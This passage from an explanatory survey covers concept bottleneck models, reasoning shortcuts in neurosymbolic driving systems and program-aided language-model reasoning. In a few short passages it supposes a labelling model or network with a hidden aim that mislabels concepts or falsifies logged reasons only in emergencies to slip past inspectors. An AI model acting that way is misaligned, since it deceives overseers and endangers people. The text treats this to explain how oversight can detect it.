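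*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains why such codes are easy to read. A network's activations may contain thousands of numbers, but they tend to vary in far fewer independent ways. Suppose m numbers z are enough to describe the activations, so that a = Uz for some fixed matrix U. A random matrix P with at least m rows then produces meaningless scores c = Pa = PUz. There are at least as many scores as unknowns, so the executor can solve for z, rebuild a and apply the original classifier. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, models with real concept lists did only slightly better than models with random lists of the same length.

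Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the concepts directly on artificial pictures of single objects, each with a known shape, colour and texture. There were 36 classes, so guessing would be right about 3% of the time. For each model, they compared the executor it had learned with one that applied the correct rule (such as "red, striped and square means class 12") to the model's concept scores. If the scores match their names, the correct rule should give the right class.

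| How the model learned its concepts | Concepts right | Learned executor | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on the task's own pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on unrelated pictures, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3, a newer vision model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
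| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned executor was almost perfect every time because it had adapted to whatever the scores contained. With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule did barely better than guessing, even though 85% of the concept labels were right. The detector often missed concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a model that usually marks concepts as absent can score well and still miss the ones it needs.

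Random label errors did almost no damage, and Schmalwasser and colleagues show why. Let δ(x) be the machine's label for a picture minus the true label. Training on the machine's labels gives the same concept layer as training on true ones if

E[δ(x) ⊗ f(x)] = 0,

that is, if the errors are unrelated to the network's activations. Random slips then cancel out over many pictures. But if a labeller reports "boat" whenever it sees water, the errors line up with the activations for water, and the layer learns to call water a boat.

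Schmalwasser and colleagues propose an easy test for likely errors in concepts learned from a separate image collection. They train a simple classifier to tell that collection's activations from those of the task's images. The more easily the classifier separated the two, the larger the concept errors tended to be, with a correlation above 0.9. The test needs no concept labels for the task.

### Which part of the picture a concept depends on

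As the bird models showed, a correct concept score can come from the wrong part of the picture. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) tested this by blacking out parts of bird photographs. Covering the tail should change the prediction for tail colour, and covering the head should not.

In the label-free model, covering the relevant part moved the average concept prediction by 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1, and covering an unrelated part moved it by 0.052. Machine labels can't be the only cause, because a standard model with human labels did little better, at 0.113 for the relevant part and 0.107 for an unrelated one. The difference was larger on everyday scenes with objects such as bowls and spoons, where the standard model's figures were 0.144 and 0.095. Raman and colleagues did not test a label-free model on these scenes.

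Raman and colleagues also drew pictures in which each position held a triangle or a square, independently of the rest. A seven-layer network identified every shape correctly, but by searching for the most damaging changes elsewhere in the picture, they could push its prediction for a shape all the way from one answer to the other. These were artificial changes that a camera would be unlikely to produce. When they swapped in ordinary pictures with the same shape at that position, predictions moved far less, provided the training set had included enough combinations of shapes.

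This suggests that AI-generated pictures could be useful, as well as AI-generated labels. Pictures of birds with heads and tails that rarely occur together would break the correlation between the two found in real photographs.

### An unnamed path beside the named concepts

With the same underlying network, the repaired model of Tapli and colleagues got 85.5% on the ImageNet task, against 91.3% for a classifier that read the activations directly. Many designers recover the difference with a side channel, which gives the executor unnamed numbers z alongside the concepts c. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, write all such models in one form:

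p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z), summing over c and z.

They then switch the side channel off by replacing p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every picture. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of pictures for which the model gives the same answer with the side channel on and off. By the statistical bound they use, a score measured on 1,000 pictures is within about four percentage points of the true value, with 95% confidence.

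Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves, so the side channel was not needed. They therefore penalised disagreement between the two modes during training. In one model that predicted whether celebrities looked young, accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, while much of the executor's weight moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair.

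The trade-off between accuracy and independence from the side channel is worse when the executor is too simple for the task. A linear layer can't compute "exactly one of these two concepts is true", because no weighted sum separates the cases. A side channel lets the network compute that step itself and pass the result to the executor. On digit addition, linear executors could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. More flexible executors achieved both, but they are harder for a person to read.

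Some models use the side channel to choose a rule for each picture. Debot and Marra describe a case with five true concepts, where the network could choose a rule that requires all five, requires only one, or always answers yes. Each rule gives the same correct answer, and a reader can follow any of them, but the reason for the choice stays in the network, which makes this a form of hidden selection.

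An overseer can at least compare the answers to a single case with the side channel on and off. If the answer changes, the named concepts do not account for the decision.

### Concept layers inside language models

Sun and colleagues brought the design to language models in 2025 with Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models (CB-LLMs). ChatGPT supplied the concepts for sorting reviews and news articles, such as "sport" and "business" for news. Such lists are too narrow for a model that has to write about any topic. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another design, which keeps an unnamed path and uses adversarial training to remove concept information from it. Debot and Marra object that separating the paths doesn't limit how much the model relies on the unnamed one. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) replaces the ready-made list with unnamed concept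 dimensions that the model learns at several layers.

The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, explain how its concept layer works. An ordinary language model turns the text into a list of numbers and uses it to score every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Here, a layer in between first estimates how active each concept is. Every concept has its own vector, and the model adds these vectors up in proportion to their activity before scoring the tokens. The contribution of concept i to token j is therefore

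C(i, j) = wᵢ · (vᵢ · uⱼ),

where wᵢ is the concept's activity, vᵢ its vector and uⱼ the output vector for the token. An engineer can set wᵢ to zero and know exactly how much each token's score will change.

The released model has about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 that it formed without labels, and a residual for everything else. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that over 84% of the contribution to the model's tokens comes from concepts, and that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% covers both kinds of concept, and the company gives no separate figure for the named ones. The unlabelled concepts are harder to interpret. In Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, they typically score 0.20 to 0.30 for coherence, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the named ones.

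In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the concept names came from a language model made by the French company Mistral. The model tagged 44 million passages, producing 14 million distinct tags, which software grouped into 80,000 clusters. The Mistral model then scored how coherent each cluster was. The researchers discarded the weakest clusters, had the model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller network learned to apply the resulting 33,732 labels and annotated 1.5 trillion tokens of training text.

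Madsen and colleagues knew that a language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so they checked the concepts with human annotators. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of a concept's passages and tried to name it. Across 100 concepts, the annotators found a recognisable idea in 55% of attempts, a borderline one in 27% and mostly noise in 17%. For 34 concepts, other annotators then rated several possible names without knowing who had written them. They rated the model's names about as highly as human ones, and both far higher than decoys.

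That is good evidence about the names, though it covers about one in a thousand of them. It is weaker evidence about the model, because the typical words came from passages that the labelling network had tagged, not from Steerling's own concept activity. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is still possible, because a concept labelled "sports" could also encode gender and the exact arithmetic would not reveal it.

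### What the reader of the list has to trust

A reader of a human-labelled list has to trust that the labellers knew what a bone spur looks like and that the network learned to detect the same thing. With a machine-labelled list, the reader also has to trust that the labelling model applied the word as an expert would, in pictures or text that may be unlike its training data. Experts make mistakes too, but a hospital can ask a radiologist why she marked a spur, whereas explaining why CLIP gave a score of 0.27 means interpreting another opaque network.

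It also matters whether the checks are independent. In Steerling's pipeline, the same Mistral model tagged the passages, judged the clusters and named them, so a blind spot could pass through all three steps. A labelling model with a hidden aim could likewise mislabel one concept in a narrow set of cases, and the concept layer would learn the error as part of that concept's meaning.

The case for machine labels is that without them there would usually be no concept list at all. No team of people could mark 33,000 concepts across 1.5 trillion tokens. Using the list also doesn't seem to reduce a model's ability much. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. People can also audit the list. Checking 400 randomly chosen labels is enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about five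 percentage points, however many labels there are.

An average can hide a bad concept. Auditing 33,000 concepts to the same standard would take over 13 million checks, so an auditor has to decide which concepts matter most, such as those that could justify refusing a loan. The auditor also needs to look for patterns in the errors as well as count them, because a few consistent mistakes can do more harm than many random ones.

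In *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), experts label a small share of the pictures, and a statistical model spreads those labels to similar ones. The statistical model uses the vision-language model only to judge which pictures are alike, a task the latter does more reliably than answering questions about single concepts. With expert labels on as little as 1% of the data, the concepts were more accurate than with machine labels alone. The statistical model also estimates its uncertainty, so experts can see which concepts are most worth labelling next.

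## Driving rules applied to learned symbols

In the concept models described so far, people or other AI models labelled the concepts, and the network learned to reproduce those labels. A neurosymbolic predictor usually has no such labels. Its designers write a rule that leads from symbols to an answer, and the network learns the symbols from correct answers alone. In a self-driving car, for example, a network turns a dashcam frame into symbols such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and a fixed logical rule turns the symbols into an action. People wrote the rule, anyone can read it, and the car applies it exactly, but the network's training included no labelled examples of pedestrians.

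### From a dashcam frame to an action

Suppose the rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise to go. DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic, applies such a rule in two steps. The network first gives every combination of symbols c a probability for the frame x. The program then adds up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to each action y:

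p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summing over every c for which the rule gives y.

If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The program therefore gives "stop" a probability of 0.92.

The training frames are labelled only with the correct action, and training adjusts the network to make that action more probable. On a frame where the car should stop, the probability of stopping is the sum of the probabilities the network gives to a pedestrian alone, a red light alone, and both together. Dividing the same sum differently among the three doesn't change it, so training doesn't favour the true combination.

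Some designs apply the rule less strictly. In their overview of the field, Marconato and colleagues describe the Semantic Loss, which uses the rule only as a penalty during training. After training, the network chooses the action itself, so there is no guarantee that the symbols determine the action or that the action obeys the rule.

### Twenty-seven readings of one rule

The road can be empty, have a pedestrian, have a red light, or have both. For each of these true states the network reports one of the same four states, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible readings. Most of them would make the car stop or go at the wrong time. In a reading that never changes the action, the empty road must map to itself, because it is the only state in which the car goes. Each of the three stop states can map to any of the three, because the car stops in all of them. That leaves

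1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

readings, and only one is the intended one. The other 26 are reasoning shortcuts. In one of them, the network swaps pedestrians and red lights. In another, it reports a red light whenever the car has to stop for anything. The car would then stop for a child in the road, and its log would give "red light" as the reason.

Labels quickly reduce the number of possible readings. If someone marks the correct symbols on frames that show a pedestrian and no red light, that state has only one possible reading and the count falls to 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. Labelling a second stop state leaves 3 readings, and labelling the third leaves only the intended one.

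A shortcut does no harm on the road as long as the car follows only this rule. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows how it becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the symbols in an autonomous ambulance. Suppose the ambulance has an extra rule that lets it proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is present. The table shows what the swap does in an emergency.

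| True state of the road | Symbols after the swap | Ordinary car | Ambulance, intended reading | Ambulance, swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | None | Go | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

With swapped symbols, the ambulance applies its rule exactly but drives at the pedestrian and waits at the red light. In 15 of the 27 readings, the network reports at least one of the two pedestrian states as "red light" alone, which would send the ambulance towards someone on the road.

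### Why accurate driving does not reveal the error

The 2023 paper turns this kind of count into a general formula. Let g be the true state, α(g) the state the network reports, and β the rule. The number of readings that fit the training data is

Σ 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data}, summing over all readings α.

The term 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. Subtracting one from the total, for the intended reading, gives the number of shortcuts. The formula assumes that each picture determines its true state and that the rule gives one answer per state. It counts only readings that always give the same output for the same state, though a network can also mix several such readings.

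The condition compares only actions. A reading that passes it produces the same action as the intended reading in every state the data cover, so no accuracy score can distinguish them. More data would not help, because the figure of 27 already assumes that all four states appear in training, and additional frames would only repeat those states.

If the training data include no frame with both a pedestrian and a red light, nothing constrains how the network reports that state, and the number of possible readings rises to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. In nine of them, the network would report that state as an empty road and the car would drive on.

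Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four factors, which correspond to parts of the formula:

- **The rules.** When M states lead to the same answer, they multiply the count by Mᴹ. A rule that gave a different answer for each of the four states would leave only one reading.
- **The training data.** Every state that appears adds a condition that a reading must meet.
- **The loss**, which is the quantity that training minimises. If it also required the network to reconstruct the true state from its symbols, no two states could share a report. That would leave 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 readings, but the swap would still be among them.
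- **What the network can represent.** If one part of the network saw only people and another saw only traffic lights, the pedestrian symbol could not respond to a light, and only the intended reading would remain. But dividing a street scene that way requires something that can already find people and lights.

The wording of a rule also affects which shortcuts are possible. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder shortcut, where a model satisfies "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. For example, a network trained only to satisfy "if there is a pedestrian, stop" could do so by never reporting a pedestrian. The two-way rule used here prevents this because it also requires the car to go when neither symbol is on.

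Even perfect accuracy on the actions doesn't limit how wrong the symbols can be. The overview cites a 2024 theorem by Yang and colleagues about networks that can learn any reading. Whenever several states can lead to the same answer, some such network gets every answer right while its error on the symbols is arbitrarily large.

### How often trained networks take a shortcut

The count shows how many shortcuts are possible, but not how often training ends in one. The 2023 experiments measured that frequency for DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. The last of these replaces true and false with degrees of truth. In one task, the model had to say whether the number of ones among three bits was odd. Each answer fits four of the eight states, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 readings. In another task, the model had to add two handwritten digits. The training data for both tasks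 contained every combination of bits or digits.

For each task and design, Marconato and colleagues trained models until 30 of them gave near-perfect answers, then checked the symbols those models had learned. On the bits task, every model had learned a shortcut. On addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models had learned one, as had 82.9% of those using the Semantic Loss and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks.

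Making the network process each bit or digit separately reduced the share to zero in all six cases. A network that processes both digits together can label a 3 and a 5 as two 4s. If it processes them separately, it has to give a 3 the same label whatever the other digit is, and then only the true values fit the full set of sums.

This protection failed when the data had gaps. When training included only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, each made up of two even digits or two odd digits, the Semantic Loss model had an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100 on sums but only 0.2 on digits. F1 scores account for both misses and false alarms.

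The driving test used BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam frames with four possible actions and 21 yes-or-no symbols. DeepProbLog derived the actions from the symbols.

| How the network learned its symbols | Actions (F1) | Symbols (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| From actions alone | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| From actions, with a penalty for using few of the symbols' values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| From actions and symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
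| From symbol labels alone | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The model with the worst symbols had nearly the best actions. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of symbols regardless of what was on the road. But shortcuts don't account for all the errors. Even a network trained on the symbol labels reached only about 60, partly because the symbols are hard to recognise and partly because some labels were wrong. The labels for turning left were especially poor, and training on them did not stop the network from merging those states. The gap of about 21 points between the first and third rows is a better measure of how much action-only training worsened symbol prediction.

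A faulty rule can also lead a network to produce false symbols. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from puzzles about family relationships. The program couldn't derive the answer from the facts in the story, but a network trained with a system called Scallop still reached the right answer by falsely reporting that Benjamin was Timothy's son.

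Stein and colleagues also tested a program that names a plant from its leaf's edge, shape and texture. They got these symbols from either a trained network or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they prompted but did not train. In cases where the network led to the right plant and Gemini to the wrong one, human raters disagreed with the network about the edge 58.8% of the time and about the shape 60% of the time. These figures cover only cases where the network did better than Gemini, so they don't measure its overall error rate. The figures do suggest that much of the network's advantage came from symbols that people could not see in the picture.

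Stein and colleagues conclude that engineers should prompt a large general model for the symbols instead of training a new network through the rule. This avoids training a network to output whichever symbols produce the right answer, though the general model can still get a symbol wrong. In their tests, prompting was 39 percentage points more accurate than training on the family puzzles and 31 points less accurate on the leaves. The prompted models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger ones generally came closer to the trained networks' accuracy or exceeded it.

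### Labels, extra tasks and examples

Labelling symbols directly is the most obvious remedy, but partial labelling can achieve very little. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) labelled every 4 and every 9 in the digit task with gaps, and DeepProbLog still scored only 1 out of 100 on the digits. The score reached 96 when they also added a penalty that made the network spread its answers over all ten digits. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of symbols, and 21 yes-or-no symbols have about two million combinations.

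Another approach is to train the network on several tasks that share the same symbols. In the driving example, the ordinary rule and the ambulance rule together leave 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 readings. The pedestrian symbol is correct in all four. The only possible mistake is about the colour of the light when someone is on the road, and it changes neither vehicle's behaviour.

The 2023 experiments had a similar result with arithmetic. DeepProbLog scored 0 on the digits when it learned only to add, 37.6 when it learned only to multiply, and 99.8 when it learned both together.

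However, the second task has to distinguish the concepts that the first task lets a model confuse. The overview shows that a model trained to predict both the sum of two digits and which one is larger can still learn a shortcut. Someone also has to supply correct answers for the second task, which for an ambulance would mean examples of when to cross a red light.

Prototypes need far fewer labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's network turns each picture x into a list of numbers f(x). It does the same for a few labelled examples of each symbol c and averages them into a prototype z_c. The closer a new picture is to a prototype, the more probable that symbol becomes:

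p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − z_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖f(x) − z_k‖²), summing over all the alternatives k.

Training must still make the rule's answers correct, but now it must also keep each symbol near its examples. With one labelled picture per digit, DeepProbLog's digit score rose from 4 to 96. Training an ordinary network on the same pictures and more than 150 altered copies raised the score only to 55. On a task about patterns of coloured shapes, prototypes raised the score from 25 to 94. The score fell to 65 when one symbol had no example and to 42 when two had none.

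Real driving was much harder. With 126 fully labelled frames, the symbol score on BDD-OIA rose only from 8 to 16, and results varied so much between runs that the ranges overlap. The clearer gain was that the network merged fewer distinct states. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2023 figures because they start from a much lower baseline. Prototypes rely on pictures of the same thing ending up close together, which is easier to achieve for a handwritten 7 than for an obstacle on a busy street.

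More recent research has mostly made prototypes easier to use. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, store symbol combinations that the rule allows and give more weight to those that resemble the labelled examples. Engineers therefore don't have to design a new loss for each task. An earlier method that searched the allowed combinations without examples got 27% of digits right on the task with gaps and 32% on small Sudoku boards. With one example per digit, the new method reached 96% and 99%. Galván-López and colleagues tested it on digits and drawn shapes, not on driving.

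Engineers can also check for ambiguity before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents a program that searches for other ways to assign meanings to the network's outputs under the same rules. It would flag the driving rule, because swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves the rule unchanged.

Looking for such exchanges is not enough in general, because three or more symbols can trade places in a cycle even when no two can. The general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The program can propose extra constraints to remove an ambiguity it finds. But it needs the intended meanings as input, and it examines the rules without looking at any pictures, so it can't tell whether a particular trained network recognises people.

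### Networks that report doubt about their symbols

If a shortcut remains possible, a network could at least assign low confidence to the symbols the shortcut affects. Most neurosymbolic models instead tend to assign high confidence even to symbols they have grounded wrongly, partly for mathematical reasons.

Suppose a network can detect that the car must stop but not whether the cause is a pedestrian or a red light. It should then give each cause a probability of 0.5. But many networks output a separate probability for each symbol and multiply them. With 0.5 for each, the probability that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the probability of stopping falls to 0.75 and the loss rises. To give stopping a probability of 1, the network has to give at least one symbol a probability of 1, even if it picks the wrong one.

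Members of the same research group published a method called *bears* in 2024 that works around this by training several networks together. The training rewards them for giving correct actions while disagreeing about the symbols. One may read pedestrians as red lights and another may do the reverse, so their average has low confidence in both symbols. The rule determines what counts as a green light, so all the networks agree on that symbol and the average confidence stays high. Five to ten networks are enough in practice. The newer method NeSyDM trains a single network that fills in the symbols step by step, so that later symbols can depend on earlier ones. Marconato and colleagues report that it matches or beats *bears* both at representing uncertainty and at recognising symbols in unfamiliar data.

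Neither method corrects a wrong symbol, but both show people which frames to label first. An engineer could also program the ambulance to wait whenever the pedestrian symbol is in doubt. Comparing a few separately trained networks is a rougher version of the same check. If they disagree about a symbol, at least one is wrong, but they may agree only because they all learned the same shortcut.

### Proving that a car stops for "pedestrians"

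Formal verification uses logic to prove that a system has some property in every case, for example that a car always stops when there is a pedestrian. The proof needs a definition of "pedestrian", and nobody can write one in terms of pixels. Neurosymbolic verification therefore uses a trained network's symbol for "pedestrian" as the definition.

In the driving example, such a proof covers only the symbol, so it holds for all 27 readings. As with the braking rule, it can't show that the vehicle is safe. A proof that the ambulance never proceeds while its pedestrian symbol is on would still be valid if the symbols were swapped.

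Verifiers can take the definition of a pedestrian from a second network, trained elsewhere. The proof then shows that the car stops whenever that network outputs "pedestrian", which is more informative if someone has tested the network on labelled pictures. If both networks were trained on the same actions and rules, they could share a shortcut that the proof would not reveal.

Comparing the learned symbols with what the frames show is a more direct test, and it takes far fewer labels to find a wrong grounding this way than to prevent one. A network that swaps pedestrians and red lights is wrong on every frame that shows only one of them, so a handful of labelled frames would expose the error. If the network misreads only frames that contain both, finding the error requires labelled frames of that kind.

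The same comparison limits what a network with a hidden aim could do. Under the ordinary rule, the network could falsify the reason in the log by choosing among the 27 readings, but it could never change the car's action that way. To stop the car without cause, it would have to misreport an empty road, which inspectors could spot as easily as a false bird attribute unless the frame is ambiguous. The network could also report pedestrians correctly in ordinary traffic and as red lights only in emergencies, so inspectors would need to sample emergency frames too.

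### Learning the rule as well as the symbols

People can write down traffic rules, but for many tasks they don't know the rule, so the model has to learn the rule as well as the symbols. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call the resulting errors joint reasoning shortcuts, because the symbols and the rule can both be wrong in ways that cancel out.

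In their example, a model has to determine whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs cover every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can reduce each digit to 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, without recognising which digit it is, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1, which is not a possible answer.

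By their count, 27 readings fit the data in the driving example when the rule is fixed. If the model also learns which of the four reported states mean "stop", 216 combinations of reading and rule fit. Only 8 of these are harmless variants of the intended solution, in which the two symbols are swapped or "yes" and "no" have swapped meanings, and the rule has adjusted to match. An engineer can recover the intended meanings in those 8 cases by renaming the symbols, but renaming can't help if the network reports two different states as the same one.

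Bortolotti and colleagues found that the usual remedies help much less when the rule is learned. Even with symbol labels, a model can recognise the symbols well and still learn the wrong rule, often one simpler than intended. A person can read the learned rule, and may catch an error that way if the rule is about two symbols. But no one can tell from the training answers alone that the rule is wrong. A model that recognised every digit perfectly could still learn to subtract, because no training pair had an even digit followed by an odd one.

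## Programs written by a language model and run by an interpreter

The driving models learned their symbols, and sometimes their rule, during training, but a language model that answers a question by writing a program creates both anew for each question. It selects the relevant quantities, gives each a name and a value, and writes the steps that combine them. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then carries out the program's instructions exactly and returns the answer. Here the program is the inspectable bottleneck, the language model is the generator and the interpreter is the executor.

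### Leaving the arithmetic to Python

In November 2022, *PAL* (Gao, Madaan et al., 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma et al., 2022) proposed that a language model should write out a calculation as a program and let an interpreter run it. At the time, models usually did arithmetic inside a chain of thought, and they often got it wrong after planning the solution correctly.

Gao and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. They showed it a few sample questions, each paired with a program but no answer. In one, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. Its program stores the three numbers, multiplies the price by the number of bagels and subtracts the result from 23. Codex then wrote a program in the same style for each new question, and Python ran it.

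On GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, having an interpreter run programs written by the model raised accuracy from 65.6% with an ordinary chain of thought to 72.0%. The gain was much larger when Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits. Accuracy was then 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with chain of thought. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the written reasoning was almost the same with large numbers as with small ones, so most of the errors came from arithmetic. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* reports an average gain of about 12% over chain of thought across its datasets.

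An interpreter can't correct a decision the model made before the program ran. Another sample question lists furniture, fridges and food, and asks how many vegetables there are. The program lists the vegetables and their quantities, and Python adds the quantities to get 7. By then, the model has already decided what counts as a vegetable. If the question had mentioned a tomato, the program would have shown whether the model included it, but not why.

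Variable names don't affect what Python computes either. The program would produce the same number if the model had called it `x` instead of `money_left`. Gao and colleagues found that meaningful names were critical to the model's accuracy, and such names also help a reader. But as with "pedestrian" in the driving rule, running the program doesn't confirm that a name correctly describes what it refers to.

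### Would a pear sink in water?

Lyu and colleagues extended the idea beyond arithmetic with a method called Faithful Chain-of-Thought. The model may write in Python, in a planning language or in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from stated facts and rules. It also writes comments in plain English that break the question into smaller ones.

One of their examples is the question "Would a pear sink in water?" The model first generates questions about the densities of a pear and of water, then writes its answers as Datalog. The table separates what the model supplied from what the interpreter computed.

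| Part of the program | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Comments giving both densities in English | Written by the model; the interpreter skips them |
| `Has_density("pear", 0.6)` | The model's assertion |
| `Has_density("water", 1)` | The model's assertion |
| The answer is yes only if the pear's density is greater than the water's | A rule the model asserted |
| Is 0.6 greater than 1? | Executed: no |
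| The answer to the question | Executed: no, the pear would not sink |

The interpreter looks up and compares two numbers exactly, but the model supplied everything that makes the comparison relevant to pears.

A reader can still check much of this. Textbooks give the density of water and the rule that an object sinks if it is denser than water. The pear's density is harder to check, but the reader could put a pear in a bowl of water to see whether it floats. If the model had answered only "no", the reader would have had none of these claims to check.

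The program doesn't show where the 0.6 came from. It could be the density of a crate of pears, including the air between them. A single pear is denser, perhaps dense enough to sink, but the program would run the same way. The model might also have reached "no" first and then supplied a number to match. Any density below 1 gives the same answer, so the result doesn't show whether the model recalled the number or made it up to fit.

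Lyu and colleagues concede that the translation stage, in which the language model writes the program, is still opaque. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, says this opacity leaves "plenty of room for undetected errors or bad behaviour".

Lyu and colleagues hope that people who can't program will use the comments to find and correct mistakes, but in the main experiments nothing ensured that the comments matched the code. A comment could give the pear's density as 0.6 while the code used 1.6, and the interpreter would follow the code. Someone who read only the English comments would then be checking text that had no effect on the answer.

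### What the interpreter added, and where it didn't help

The results from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest because they came from Codex, which was far weaker than current models. In a February 2023 preprint, Lyu and colleagues report that Faithful Chain-of-Thought got 72.1% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 63.1% for an ordinary chain of thought. Accuracy fell by 50.8 percentage points when the model had to work out the answer to its own program, so Codex could evidently write many programs that it could not execute correctly without an interpreter.

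The interpreter mattered less where the program was already close to the answer. On a task of planning a kitchen robot's actions, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without the interpreter. Each line of the program corresponded directly to an action, so there was little left to compute.

Lyu and colleagues sorted 100 errors on GSM8K by cause, and none came from the interpreter. In 49 the model had asked a wrong subquestion, and in 24 it had asked the right one but written code that failed to answer it. Another 12 came from misreading the problem. In one problem, for example, Martin will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats cereal for breakfast and gain 1.75 if he eats donuts. The question is how far apart the two results will be after five weeks. The correct answer is 15 pounds, but the model's program did not give the loss and the gain opposite signs, which makes the difference only 2.5. The remaining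 errors were missing subquestions, programs that broke off early, and five mistakes in the benchmark's own answers.

The method answered 63.0% of questions correctly on StrategyQA, compared with 73.2% for a chain of thought. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Lyu and colleagues found that Datalog syntax errors caused 29% of the method's failures on questions that only the chain of thought answered correctly. Codex had probably seen little Datalog in training. These questions are also hard mostly because they require finding the right facts, which an interpreter can't do.

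These scores measure only final answers. On a yes-or-no question, a program that gets its facts wrong still has a fair chance of giving the right answer, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the program is sound. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people also evaluate whether the reasoning chains are correct.

### Questions that don't translate into code

Some questions have no natural translation into a program. *FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?" A program could store verdicts on the gel and the skin, then check whether both are "good", but those verdicts are nearly the whole answer. As with "trustworthy: no" on the loan form, the code would be readable but consist mostly of the model's own judgements.

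Arakelyan and colleagues tried Faithful Chain-of-Thought with four general-purpose models, and three scored 0 on at least six of nine datasets. One of the three, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, got 85.2% on GSM8K with an ordinary chain of thought and 0 with the program method. The researchers say that the method needs models specialised in code. Syntax is a much smaller obstacle now that coding agents write programs of thousands of lines, but a program with correct syntax can still rely on a claim such as "tastes good", which nobody can look up as a fact.

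Arakelyan and colleagues' own method drops the interpreter. The model writes a logic program and then writes out a simulated run of it. This lets the method handle vague questions, and Llama's score on StrategyQA rose from 53.2% to 70.2%. However, the run is no longer guaranteed to follow the program, as it was with an interpreter, because the model can use facts that aren't in the program. Arakelyan and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness by comparing the program with the simulated run to look for such facts. Where the program does run, they also compare the simulation with a real run.

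### Programs that compute nothing

Another of Lyu and colleagues' examples asks how many dozens of eggs Claire will eat in four weeks if she has a three-egg omelette every morning. Their program multiplies 3 by 7 and by 4, divides by 12 and returns 7. The model could instead have written a single line:

`answer = 7`

The interpreter would execute this line faithfully, but all the reasoning would have taken place inside the network. A program can therefore satisfy the definition of faithful execution without explaining anything, and how much it explains depends on how much of the reasoning takes place in the program itself.

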